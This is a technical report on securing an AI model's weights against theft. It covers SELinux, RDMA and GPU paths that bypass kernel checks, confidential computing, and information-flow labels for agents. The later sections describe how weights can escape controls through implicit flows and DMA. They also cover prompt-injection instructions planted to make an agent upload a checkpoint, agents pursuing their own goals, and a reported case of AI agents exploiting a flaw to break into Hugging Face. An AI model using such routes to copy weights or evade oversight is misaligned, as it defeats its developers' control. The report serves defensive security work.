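In his 2018 bachelor's thesis, *Extending audit2allow to Provide More Restrictive Solutions*, Žárský explains that audit2allow is meant for policies with missing rules, but people often use it for other faults and give processes too many permissions. He added a warning to the tool for files whose labels differ from the default. According to O'Reilly's *Using Audit2allow*, the tool doesn't help administrators create a separate type for a program, which is often the better solution.

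Red Hat's *Allowing Access* warns that the modules audit2allow generates may allow more than necessary, and recommends asking other SELinux users to review them. But Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* tells administrators to use audit2allow when a new version of a program does something the policy doesn't cover. On a research cluster, that could happen several times a day.

Administrators make the same mistake with other kinds of access control. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) found that administrators' fixes for access-denied problems introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1 percent of the cases studied.

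### A user study of three systems

The most detailed evidence on usability comes from Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*. They recruited 46 people, mainly from computing students, a Linux user group and a security association, and analysed results from the 39 who finished. Each participant used SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM in random order, for about an hour each. With FBAC-LSM, the researchers' own prototype, the user states what a program is for, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and the software derives most of the detailed permissions from that.

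Participants had to restrict two programs without breaking them: the Opera web browser and a Tetris game that the researchers had modified to act as a Trojan horse. Participants also rated each system on a standard usability questionnaire.

| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean usability score out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Participants who put an Opera policy into force | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
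| Of those, participants whose Opera still ran | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |

Only 3 of 31 participants therefore ended up with a working browser that SELinux actually restricted. Another three wrote a policy but left it in permissive mode. The graphical tool used this mode by default, and users had to edit a file by hand to turn enforcement on. The 31 exclude seven participants whose SELinux machines froze at start-up, apparently because of rules they had written, so the table probably overstates how well participants did with SELinux.

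The game produced little usable data for SELinux. An existing rule in Fedora's policy stopped 22 participants from creating a policy for the game, and the error message was so obscure that the researchers missed the problem in their pilot study. Of the nine people with usable results, two put a policy into force.

AppArmor has a learning mode, in which the user runs a program and then approves or rejects each access it attempted. In one study, the finished configuration let a game read the file of hashed passwords on 28 of 38 machines. Eleven participants had no AppArmor policy in force for the game, so at least 17 of the other 27 had a policy that allowed this access. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, and security professionals and Linux administrators were among those who noticed nothing suspicious.

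If a tampered package is already sending data to an attacker while a policy tool learns a job's normal behaviour, the tool will propose rules that permit the transfer. Schreuders and colleagues also point out that people usually run the program unrestricted during this period, so the package could copy the checkpoint before the policy exists.

The researchers had an interest in FBAC-LSM doing well, although they didn't tell participants who had made it. The study used the SELinux tools from Fedora 11, released in 2009, and participants couldn't search the internet for help. The results are good evidence that newcomers struggle to write a policy for a desktop program in an hour, but much weaker evidence that a security engineer would struggle to restrict one server program in several weeks. The study didn't measure how often people turn SELinux off.

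*Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), a study of another Linux mechanism for restricting programs, found little research on how usable such tools are and named Schreuders and colleagues' work as the closest. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026) cites a survey-based guideline from a Japanese government agency, which concluded that applying SELinux to a web server takes a lot of work. The standard policy assumes a different environment from the administrator's. TOMOYO is a rival to SELinux, but that complaint is consistent with Red Hat's own advice about new software versions.

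### How many machines run without it

The only large counts of SELinux use come from smolt, a tool that collected information about Fedora users' machines. In February 2008, it showed SELinux enabled on 46.7 percent of 347,347 registered hosts. Morris doubted this figure in *SELinux smolt stats* (2008) because smolt had collected SELinux data only since Fedora 8, and many of the hosts ran older versions. For Fedora 8 alone, he found 94 percent. He also confirmed that "enabled" didn't mean enforcing, so some of those machines may have been in permissive mode.

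Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, put the overall figure at 68.9 percent by July 2010 but noted that the data had gaps. He was replying to a developer who said that nobody he knew enabled SELinux. Sundaram objected that package maintainers who don't test with SELinux in enforcing mode cause failures for the many users who keep the default.

More recent counts are hard to find, and there doesn't appear to be a public one for GPU clusters or AI companies. Most other evidence is anecdotal and conflicting. A comment by indolering (2020) in *LSM stacking and the future* quotes someone as saying that every Fedora and Red Hat user they knew had SELinux off. The same comment includes a report that SELinux's troubleshooting tool fixes most problems with little fuss.

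Peltier (2012), in *selinux on/off percentage*, described a research environment, which makes his account more relevant here. He kept SELinux in enforcing mode on almost all his servers, except one or two that ran old code that would have taken months to work out. He left it off on desktops and said SELinux was very difficult to manage for research. If his servers used the targeted policy, though, that policy would have done little to restrict researchers' own programs.

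Vendors' instructions show that turning SELinux off is an accepted practice, but they don't show how common it is. Akamai's *Changing SELinux Modes*, a guide for hosting customers, recommends enforcing mode but says users may sometimes need to use permissive mode or disable SELinux.

### Where enforcement has lasted

Android is the strongest counterexample. Google introduced SELinux in version 4.3, according to Linux Journal's *Securing Linux*, and from version 5.0, in 2014, Android enforced it for all processes, including apps. Google and the phone manufacturers write the policy, rather than users or app developers, and they can test it on known hardware before selling the phone. App developers have to make their programs work within it.

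Even specialists find Android's SELinux policy hard to maintain. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018) reports that the policy had 91 object classes and 1,603 permissions by July 2017, and that developers commonly fed denials into audit2allow and added the resulting rules. An expert who tried *SELint* (2016), a tool for checking Android policies, said most manufacturers wrote policy only occasionally. Android shows that a company can keep enforcement on across a huge number of devices, but some of the rules may still be too broad.

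Linux distributions have also become more willing to enable SELinux by default. eWeek reported that Fedora Core 2 shipped with SELinux off because its developers needed time to see how it affected the full range of users' applications. Fedora now has a release test that requires enforcing mode after a default installation. In February 2025, openSUSE Tumbleweed made SELinux in enforcing mode the default for new installations (DeMaio 2025, *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default*). Users can still choose AppArmor, and openSUSE didn't convert existing machines. These defaults work partly because the distribution writes rules for common services and, at least in Red Hat's targeted policy, leaves logged-in users almost unrestricted.

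Until version 6.4, in 2023, the Linux kernel let a system disable SELinux during start-up, before loading a policy. Moore (2023), in *selinux*, the patch that removed this feature, explains that it made the kernel's security hooks harder to protect from tampering. He had heard of only one case of breakage in the several years since developers announced the removal. The change makes the kernel safer, but running a machine without SELinux is not much harder, because administrators can still disable it with the boot option `selinux=0`. The patch also left permissive mode unchanged.

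Fedora's own servers are closer to what an AI company would need. Before Fedora 11, its administrators collected denials, sent them to Walsh at Red Hat every week, corrected the causes and installed the new policy. According to the project's Fedora ticket, they planned to switch machines to enforcing mode once they had gone months without a denial. This took patience and an expert, but it worked on at least three servers, each with a fixed job.

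### Serving hosts and research hosts

A host that only serves model A has the same advantages. It runs few programs, and the company's security engineers can write the policy instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty when something fails. They could develop it in permissive mode on a test machine with a checkpoint of random numbers, so that no real weights are at risk. They would test each new version of the serving program or GPU driver the same way before installing it on a real host. Denials in normal operation should then be rare enough for someone to investigate each one, and there is a good chance that administrators will leave enforcement on.

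A detailed policy for each program would probably fail on research hosts, because code that changes hourly will keep needing files, libraries and connections that nobody anticipated. If researchers have to wait for a security engineer each time, they will press for permissive mode or for broad rules from audit2allow. No study has tested this on an AI cluster, but Peltier's experience and Red Hat's warning about new software versions both suggest it would happen.

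If research stays on a private cluster with a single label, SELinux could instead let jobs do almost anything inside the cluster and block connections outside it. Such a policy would rarely interfere with legitimate work, so people would have less reason to turn it off. Researchers also shouldn't have the administrator rights needed to change the mode or install policy modules. A firewall outside each host should block the same connections, since it would keep working if someone switched SELinux to permissive mode.

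## Data paths that bypass the operating system's checks

Even in enforcing mode, SELinux controls only the transfers that pass through kernel code containing a check. When a job reads model A's checkpoint ordinarily, it requests each block of data from the kernel, and SELinux can deny any of those requests. For many fast transfers on a GPU cluster, the kernel instead approves a connection or a region of memory once, and a device then moves the data by direct memory access (DMA), without involving the processor. No kernel code runs for the individual transfers, so the same approval covers a few kilobytes or the whole checkpoint.

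### Remote direct memory access

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a program on one machine read or write memory on another through their network cards. GPU clusters use it over InfiniBand and Ethernet. The program first registers a region of memory with the kernel, which lets the network card use that region, and creates a queue pair, with one queue for sending and one for receiving. The program then puts requests directly into the queues, and the card carries them out. If the weights are in a registered region, a connected machine with the region's access key can copy them without opening a file or involving any software on the machine that holds them.

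The kernel can still control who creates a queue pair. Jurgens (2017), in *SELinux support for Infiniband RDMA*, added a check at that point. A program needs the kernel's help to initialise a queue pair, and has to specify a port and a partition. Jurgens explains that a partition is a group of machines that can communicate with each other, much like a virtual local network on Ethernet. Each packet carries the partition's 16-bit number, which engineers call a partition key although it doesn't encrypt anything. The hardware lets a queue pair send and receive only packets with its partition's key.

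A central program called the subnet manager decides which partitions each port may use. SELinux therefore has one permission for using a partition and another for managing the network through a port. Suppose the company has one partition for hosts that hold weights and another for the rest of the cluster. Its policy might include these rules:

```
allow train_t weights_pkey_t:infiniband_pkey access;
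allow subnet_mgr_t weights_port_t:infiniband_endport manage_subnet;
```

The first rule lets training jobs use the weights partition. Unless another rule lets them use the general partition, they can't send weights over InfiniBand to a host that belongs only to that partition. The second rule lets the subnet manager configure the network. Other programs on the host shouldn't have this permission, because they could use it to change which partitions a port belongs to. The default policy is looser because, according to Red Hat (2017), ports start without labels and system administrators may manage the network through unlabelled ports.

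If the policy changes, the kernel rechecks existing queue pairs and shuts down any that no longer have permission. This is better than a single check at setup, but it can't recover data that has already left. The check also applies to the partition, not the data sent over it, so a training job that is allowed to exchange updates with another host can send that host the whole checkpoint over the same connection.

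These SELinux controls don't cover RDMA over Ethernet, so the company has to rely on the network switches to separate the hosts that hold weights from other machines. The host's firewall doesn't help, because RDMA traffic bypasses it. Switches and InfiniBand partitions also keep working if someone turns SELinux off on a host.

### Direct transfers to accelerators and the IOMMU

A network card can also read GPU memory directly, using a feature NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. The fastest transfers of new weights during reinforcement learning work this way. A related feature moves data between storage drives and GPU memory. A job still has to open a file to load a checkpoint from a drive, so SELinux checks the labels as usual, but the job can send weights already in GPU memory without opening a file. The kernel sets up the queue pair and gives the card access to the GPU memory, but the weights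 never enter host memory, where security software might look for them.

The main hardware control on DMA is the IOMMU (input–output memory management unit), which sits between devices and main memory. For each device, the kernel fills in a table of the memory pages the device may read or write, and the IOMMU blocks requests for any other page. Without it, a network card with compromised firmware might be able to read the serving program's memory, including any weights there.

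The IOMMU checks devices and addresses, not labels. If the researcher's job loads model A and registers that memory for sending, the kernel adds the pages to the card's table and the IOMMU allows the transfer. Some transfers between devices never reach the IOMMU because a switch inside the server passes them directly from one device to the other. A hardware setting can force these transfers through the IOMMU, but administrators often turn it off because it slows communication between GPUs. Turning it off may be acceptable on a server that handles only model A, but it is harder to justify on one that different teams share.

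### User-space drivers and GPU device files

Some storage and network software takes over a device from the kernel for speed. The kernel checks whether the program may open the device and sets up the IOMMU, and then the program sends commands to the device directly. Such a storage program reads numbered blocks from the drive instead of files, so file permissions and SELinux file labels have no effect. A network program can send packets that bypass the host's firewall.

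The company can use SELinux to limit which programs may open these devices. It should also keep data with different labels on separate drives, since a program that controls a drive can read everything on it. It should filter outgoing traffic at the network switch.

GPUs have a similar gap. A program reaches the GPU through device files, and the kernel checks permission when the program opens them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced this process on an NVIDIA H100. They found that NVIDIA's closed-source software inside the program mainly handled moving data and launching GPU code, which they couldn't observe from the kernel. An SELinux rule can therefore control whether a program may use a GPU, but not what the program copies to or from it. The safest arrangement is to give each GPU to one job at a time, keep its device files out of other jobs' containers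 and clear its memory between jobs.

### Memory mapped before a policy change

A program can also map a file, which makes the file's contents appear as part of the program's own memory. Programs commonly load weights this way. SELinux checks permission when the program creates the mapping. The program then reads the weights with ordinary processor instructions, and the kernel fetches each part of the file from disk when the program first needs it, without another SELinux check.

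Nakamura's rechecking applies to read requests, so it doesn't cover mapped files. If an administrator changes the label on model A's checkpoint while a job has it mapped, the job can keep reading the rest of the file. The company should therefore stop any running job that loses permission under a new policy. It can also withhold SELinux's separate `map` permission, as the earlier policy for the serving program does. That program would then have to load the checkpoint with ordinary reads, which SELinux can cut off partway through.

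### Management controllers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. It has its own software and often its own network port. The main kernel can check a program on the host that tries to contact the controller, but not someone who connects through the controller's own port. On some controllers, that person might be able to start the server from a different disk with no SELinux policy, or replace its firmware. Gu and colleagues' list of threats includes an attacker who uses the controller to change a GPU's configuration.

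The company should put these controllers on a separate network that no research job can reach, and configure them to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. It should also treat anyone who can log in to a controller as an administrator of the host.

### Administrators, privileged containers and kernel flaws

An RDMA transfer avoids SELinux's checks but leaves them working for everything else, whereas someone who controls the kernel can change the checks. An administrator might install a new policy or load a kernel module that reads any program's memory. A process in a privileged container can have much the same power, and the July 2026 networking flaw gave that power to an ordinary user inside a container.

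More label rules won't stop an attacker who can make the kernel ignore them. The company can install security updates quickly, give fewer people administrator rights, require a second person to approve sensitive changes and set the kernel to accept only signed modules. Switches and firewalls outside the host would still limit where the weights could go, as long as the attacker doesn't administer those too.

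### Confidential computing on accelerators

Confidential computing is designed to protect a program even from the kernel of the machine it runs on. The program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host doesn't have. On recent NVIDIA hardware, the protection also covers the GPU. Data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU through a shared buffer that the host can read, so the sender encrypts the data and the receiver decrypts it.

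The company can keep the checkpoint encrypted until the hardware proves what software is running, a step called attestation. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a draft standard for this from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. The protected machine first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The processor, and the GPU if the policy requires it, produce signed evidence that links the challenge to a measurement of the running software. If the evidence is valid and the measurement matches an approved one, the broker encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that machine can use it. An administrator who had altered the serving program could not obtain the key this way.

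These measures protect the weights from the host but not from the program that uses them. If the company approved a virtual machine in which the researcher could run any code, that code could upload model A to the outside bucket. A flaw in the approved software could have the same result. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. Confidential computing is therefore most useful for a fixed serving program, preferably with SELinux running inside the virtual machine.

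Independent evidence about NVIDIA's design is limited because much of the design is secret. Gu and colleagues found that the host could still read some information about commands sent to the GPU and could estimate the size of some transfers from their timing. They couldn't verify how NVIDIA's closed software protects the weights, although they expected it to encrypt them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives some support for that expectation. It reports that about 8.44 gibibytes passed through the decryption software while about 8.25 gibibytes moved from a GPU to the processor. But Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and their tests measured speed rather than security.

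Physical attacks are a more serious problem. In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys using a device placed between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that it works against protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors. It can also extract attestation keys, which sign the evidence that a machine is protected. Attackers could use those keys to run AI workloads without NVIDIA's protection. A key broker might then release the weights to an unprotected machine, because a signature made with a stolen key looks genuine. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. But a dishonest administrator may already control the kernel. SC Media says neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. The company would therefore still need to guard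 the servers, and would take a larger risk in a rented data centre.

NVIDIA's protection covers more of the hardware with each generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that GPU memory and the direct links between GPUs were unencrypted in H100 systems, and that the later Blackwell generation encrypts both. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, Blackwell systems can protect up to eight GPUs together. NVIDIA puts the figure at 72 for its newer Rubin racks. Blackwell still relies on the server's processor for part of its protection, whereas *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a security task force (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would require accelerators to block the host by themselves.

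On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, turning on confidential computing disabled GPUDirect RDMA, so data for another server had to pass through the CPUs at both ends. This closes one path around the kernel, but large training runs depend on fast transfers between servers, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the slowdown. A newer standard, TDISP, is designed to allow protected direct transfers, but their system didn't yet support it.

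Within one server, the slowdown is modest. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1 to 3 percent when running well-configured models and 10 to 13 percent for most training, although one 8-bit training setup took 24 percent longer. Standard software for running models lost 30 to 40 percent until they adjusted it. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed, but its own results include throughput losses of up to 7.5 percent. Encrypted transfers from the processor to each GPU ran at about 10 gigabytes per second, so loading model A onto eight GPUs would take at least 12 seconds. That delay matters little for a serving program that loads the weights once and then runs for days.

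Support for confidential computing also varies between manufacturers. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter, says that Google's AI chips (TPUs) didn't yet support it, and that Anthropic used TPUs alongside chips from Amazon and NVIDIA. A company with a similar mix could restrict model A to the chips with this protection. On any others, it would have to trust the host's kernel and administrators with the weights.

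## Tracking information after it has been read

Confidential computing doesn't restrict the program that uses model A's weights, and a Bell–LaPadula system restricts it only as a whole. Once the program has read the checkpoint, the system treats all its output as weights, even a line giving only the time. Information-flow tracking labels smaller pieces of data and updates the labels as the program computes, so it can separate results that depend on the weights from those that don't.

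### How labels spread through a program

The label of a result is the join of the labels of its inputs, which means the lowest label that dominates all of them in Denning's lattice. With ⊔ for the join, the rule for addition is:

> label(a + b) = label(a) ⊔ label(b)

Other calculations follow the same rule. If a program adds a weight to an Internal number, the sum therefore has the label (Weights, {A}), or "Weights" for short. This five-line program reads a single bit from the checkpoint:

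```
1  w = first_bit("model-a.ckpt")
2  n = 5
3  y = w + n
4  x = 0
5  if w == 1: x = 1
```

| Line | Variable | Label from the inputs alone | Label if the branch counts as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w, a bit of a weight | Weights | Weights |
| 2 | n, a constant | Internal | Internal |
| 3 | y, the sum of w and n | Weights | Weights |
| 4 | x, a constant | Internal | Internal |
| 5 | x, now equal to w | Internal | Weights |

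Line 5 copies w into x through one of Denning's implicit flows, without using w in a calculation. If w is 1, the program sets x to 1, and otherwise x stays at 0. Because the assigned 1 is a constant, a tracker that looks only at the inputs to each assignment leaves x labeled Internal, and the job could post x to the dashboard. A loop could repeat this for all eight trillion bits of the checkpoint.

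To catch it, the tracker has to count a branch's condition as an input to everything the branch assigns. This is hard while the program is running. When w is 1, the assignment runs and the tracker raises x to Weights. When w is 0, the assignment never runs, so x is still an Internal 0, and anyone who sees it can work out that w was 0.

*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) avoids the problem by checking the source code before the program runs. The checker examines both outcomes of the branch and rejects the program unless x's label is at least as restrictive as w's. A rejection reveals something about the program but nothing about w, whereas a running program that stops at a failed check may reveal the data. Another remedy is to restrict everything the program writes after the branch, but Myers and Liskov thought this too limiting to be practical.

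### Owners and readers

Myers and Liskov also wanted labels to work for people who don't trust each other and have no common administrator. In their decentralised label model, a label lists the owners whose data went into a value and the readers each owner allows. A person may read the value only if every owner allows it.

For example, an outside testing company might give the researcher confidential questions to run on model A:

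| Data | Label |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | {training team: training team, researcher} |
| Test questions | {testing company: testing company, researcher} |
| Scores | {training team: training team, researcher; testing company: testing company, researcher} |

The scores depend on both the weights and the questions, so their label names both owners, and only the researcher is on both owners' lists of permitted readers. The researcher can't add anyone, because a reader has no power over the label. A program acting for the training team can add readers to that team's list or remove the team's restriction, but the testing company's restriction remains until the company agrees too, so neither side can publish the scores alone.

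Model A's weights have only one owner, so this flexibility is more useful for joint evaluations than for protecting the checkpoint. Myers and Liskov's proposal for untrusted code is more relevant. They describe medical researchers who run another organisation's statistics package on patient records. The package can calculate with the records but not release them, because everything it could write to has a label. Similarly, a plotting package could use the weights but not send them to its author. This protection requires a trusted compiler and computer, and it doesn't stop a program from sending signals through timing.

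### From single variables to whole machines

Later systems applied labels at different levels of detail:

| System | What it tracks | What escapes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jif | Variables in source code | Timing signals and unchecked code | Little at run time, but programmers have to add labels |
| Asbestos, HiStar and Flume | Processes, and the files and messages they use | Timing signals | Flume slowed a wiki by 43 percent for reads and 34 percent for writes |
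| TaintDroid | Variables, messages and files on a phone | Implicit flows | 14 percent on a processor-heavy test |
| CamFlow | Events that the kernel can see, such as reading a file | Copying within a process's memory | Depends on how much it records |

Jif, an extension of the Java programming language, implemented the decentralised label model. Researchers used it for projects such as an experimental electronic voting system, but it was never widely used. Labelling AI software this way would be a huge task. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, imports 244 code libraries and received about 7,500 changes in a year.

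Asbestos and HiStar were experimental operating systems of the mid-2000s, and Flume (2007) added similar controls to Linux. In Flume, a user marks secret data with a tag. A process must take on the tag before it can read the data, and can then send data only to processes that also have the tag. The internet has no tags, so the researcher's job couldn't upload model A to the outside bucket. This rule is close to the Bell–LaPadula ban on writing down, except that any user can create a tag and decide which programs may remove it. HiStar's developers used a similar method to run a virus scanner that could read private files but not send them anywhere. None of the three systems became widely used.

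TaintDroid (2010) used taint tracking, in which a label marks data from a sensitive source and follows it from one instruction to the next. It worked inside the interpreter that ran Android apps. *GPU Taint Tracking* (Hayes, Li and colleagues, 2017) attributes TaintDroid's low overhead to its use of the interpreter and its fairly coarse tracking. TaintDroid's developers tested 30 popular apps and found 68 possible misuses of private information. An app designed to evade TaintDroid could have used a branch like the one on line 5, so the results are better evidence about careless apps than about malicious ones. Android later dropped that interpreter and compiled apps into machine code instead.

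CamFlow (2017) records provenance, meaning where data came from and what happened to it. It logs events using the same kind of kernel hooks as SELinux and links them into a graph. An investigator can start at the checkpoint and follow the links to every file and connection that the weights might have reached. A record like this might have connected Ding's PDFs to the Google documents he copied. The search would also return many files without weights, because the graph shows only that a process read the checkpoint and later wrote a file, not what it wrote. A provenance record alone helps a company find a theft but doesn't prevent it, and CamFlow remains mainly a research tool.

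### Tracking weights on GPUs

Everything a model generates depends on its weights, so under the join rule a chat reply gets the same label as a copy of the checkpoint. A trusted program has to lower that label before a customer can see the reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels for AI agents that measure how much information an output carries about its source. A short reply would then get a much lower label than a copied checkpoint, but no working system of this kind appears to exist for weights.

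Labels also take up space. *KingsGuard* (2026) describes a processor that stores one bit of label for every 64 bits of memory. At that ratio, model A's labels would take up about 16 GB, and the hardware would have to fetch and update them as it calculated. Giving one label to each tensor (an array of numbers, such as the weight matrix of one layer) would take much less memory and processing.

Hayes and colleagues built what they describe as the first taint tracker for GPU programs. Their tool rewrites a compiled program so that it updates labels as it runs. To save time, it doesn't track instructions that can't involve sensitive data, such as those that work out which part of a task each thread should do. The rewritten programs still took three times as long as the originals on average, and 5.7 times as long in the worst case. The tests used one desktop graphics card and seven programs, three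 of them from image recognition, so they give only a rough idea of the slowdown on a modern cluster.

The tool checks labels when a program asks to copy data out of GPU memory. Hayes and colleagues say all communication with other devices needs such a request. But GPUDirect RDMA doesn't need a separate request for each copy, so a modern version of the tool would have to check labels when a program registers the memory and again whenever new data enters that memory.

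Shi and colleagues' system, GIFT, reduces the overhead by using rules, worked out in advance, for how data moves through each GPU program. A small trusted monitor controls the GPUs and runs only programs that have a rule. Before starting a program, the monitor applies its rule on the server's CPU to update the labels, often while the GPU is still busy with earlier work. Each label covers a whole segment of a tensor, such as the row that belongs to one user. On a server with eight GPUs, GIFT reduced maximum throughput by at most 4.1 percent. A version that also used confidential computing, on a single H100, reduced it by up to 10.7 percent, mainly because of NVIDIA's encrypted transfers.

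GIFT is designed to protect each user's data from other users, not to protect the weights. Its monitor marks the weights as "parameter" data, but when a GPU program combines them with a user's prompt, the monitor labels the result as the user's alone. The join rule would also add the weights' label, so users could not receive their replies without a further exemption.

A company could extend GIFT with a rule that no memory marked "parameter" may leave the GPU, which would stop a direct copy. But multiplying a weight matrix by the right input can return part of the matrix unchanged, and GIFT's rule for multiplication would label that result as the user's. So the company would also have to limit which inputs reach each GPU program and how much data each user receives.

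GIFT is also better suited to serving than to research. Shi and colleagues prepared rules for 29 families of GPU programs, partly by hand. A researcher who wrote a new GPU program would have to wait for someone to analyse it. If the source code weren't available, the company would have to infer an approximate rule from the program's behaviour, and that rule might miss some flows.

Training on many machines would be even harder to track. GPUs repeatedly combine their results, and each combined tensor needs a label based on all its sources. GIFT can track these exchanges between the GPUs it controls. A large training job would also have to send labels between servers, and the company would have to trust every server to preserve them.

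Other researchers have labelled tensors for narrower purposes. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) pairs each tensor with a second tensor of labels to verify that one user's input can't affect another user's output when a model processes their inputs together. *Dooly* (2026) follows labels through model-serving software to help predict its performance, not to protect data. Little other work tracks information on accelerators, and no published system appears to track weights through a full training job.

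### Labels for AI agents

Researchers have done more work on labels for AI agents, mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by who may see it and whether it comes from a trusted source. The agent's context, the text on which its language model bases the next step, gets the join of the labels of everything in it. Before each tool call, such as sending an email, a separate program compares the labels with a policy and can block the call regardless of the language model's output.

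If every document went straight into the context, the context's label would soon block many useful actions. FIDES therefore puts documents into variables and shows the language model only the variables' names. When the agent needs a fact from a document, a second, "quarantined" model reads it and returns an answer in a fixed format. The quarantined model has no tools, so instructions planted in the document can't make it take actions.

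Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines everyday tasks with planted attacks. With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every attack. When the same policies applied to FIDES and a basic agent, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks on average with GPT-4o and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies switched off, practical attacks succeeded, and the extra steps in FIDES reduced task completion by 6.3 percent. Both models date from 2024, so the task results are weak evidence of how useful a current agent would be under FIDES.

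CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model turns the user's request into a Python program without seeing untrusted data, while a quarantined model processes that data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which is about using CaMeL with several agents, reports that CaMeL was much more secure than defences such as filtering the available tools, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness.

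Three papers from 2026 address some of the limits of these designs. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets an agent that has read untrusted data keep using tools, as long as the labels allow each call. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that FIDES's guarantee of secrecy ignores implicit flows, so an agent could reveal a secret through its choice of action, and proposes a formal method that tracks such choices. Labels also tend to rise as agents exchange data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated rearranging the agents, which reduced this rise but did not prevent it.

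Microsoft has begun to build these controls into its products. Its *Information-flow control* describes labels in the server that connects agents to GitHub, a security module in its Agent Framework, and an experimental setting in GitHub Copilot's command-line interface that doesn't yet cover every tool. In one example, an agent reads an email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. A reply based on both is labeled {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without a person's approval.

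### If an agent could read model A

The researcher might ask an agent to summarise a folder of test results, and one file might contain planted instructions to upload the checkpoint. Once the agent had read that file, FIDES would mark its context as untrusted, and a suitable policy on the upload tool would block the call. This would improve on file permissions alone.

The same policy might allow the upload if the researcher asked for it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lets a tool send data out if every recipient may read it, or if the agent is working in a trusted context. The second condition is sensible for email, since people often choose to share their own documents. For weights, it could allow an upload by a dishonest researcher, an outsider using the researcher's account, or an agent that was pursuing a goal of its own and had read only trusted files. The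 company should therefore block any upload of weights to a recipient who isn't allowed to read them, whoever or whatever requested it.

The agent also doesn't have to read the weights into its context to copy them. A terabyte wouldn't fit, so it would probably run a command that copied the file. FIDES can check the command before it runs and label what it returns, but it doesn't track the data that a script moves while running. An operating system that labels processes could block that transfer. The company could run all the agent's commands at (Weights, {A}), with no connection to anything at a lower label, and use FIDES or CaMeL to control the agent's messages and other tools.

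Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't see the queries sent to the agent's language model. But if an outside provider runs that model, each query sends the provider the text in the agent's context, including any piece of the weights the agent has printed there. An agent with access to the checkpoint should therefore use a language model on the company's own servers.

These systems control an agent only when it acts through the tools they check. Gregory and colleagues cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and exploited a vulnerability to break in. An agent that found a similar flaw in the software around it might be able to copy the weights without making a tool call that FIDES could block.

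## Label creep, declassification and derived checkpoints

Combining labels can raise them but never lower them, so more files end up with the highest label as people and programs combine data. Security engineers call this label creep. Somebody then has to decide which of those files can safely have a lower label. For model A, this decision depends on how much a file made from the weights reveals about them.

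### The high-water mark

Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, gave a formal version of that 1960s system's rule for labelling new files. Written as a join, the label of a new file depends on all the files the job has opened so far, f₁ to fₙ:

> label(new file) = label(f₁) ⊔ label(f₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(fₙ)

Weissman called this combined label the "high-water mark". It can't rise above the job's clearance.

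Suppose the researcher fine-tunes model A, which means training it further for a particular task. He then tests the result on 20 sets of questions, draws 12 plots and writes a report.

| Files | Number | Total size | Label | Enough to run a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 1 | 1 TB | (Weights, {A}) | Yes |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 1 | 1 TB | (Weights, {A}) | Yes |
| Answers to the questions | 20 | 100 MB | (Weights, {A}) | No |
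| Plots | 12 | 1 MB | (Weights, {A}) | No |
| Report | 1 | 2 MB | (Weights, {A}) | No |

All 35 files have the top label, but only two would give a thief a working model. The other 33 take up about 0.01% as much space as the base checkpoint. Splitting the work into separate jobs wouldn't help, because each job would read a file the previous one wrote.

Weissman acknowledged that the rule rarely labels a file too low but tends to label files created late in a job too high. For example, if a researcher opens a checkpoint and then types staff-meeting minutes in the same job, the minutes would get too high a label.

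Later designers tried labels that followed information more closely as it moved between windows and files. Anderson, Stajano and Lee write in *Security Policies* that these labels rose "too far too fast" when the software worked correctly. Labels that rose more slowly missed some of the flows they were meant to stop.

### What, who, where and when

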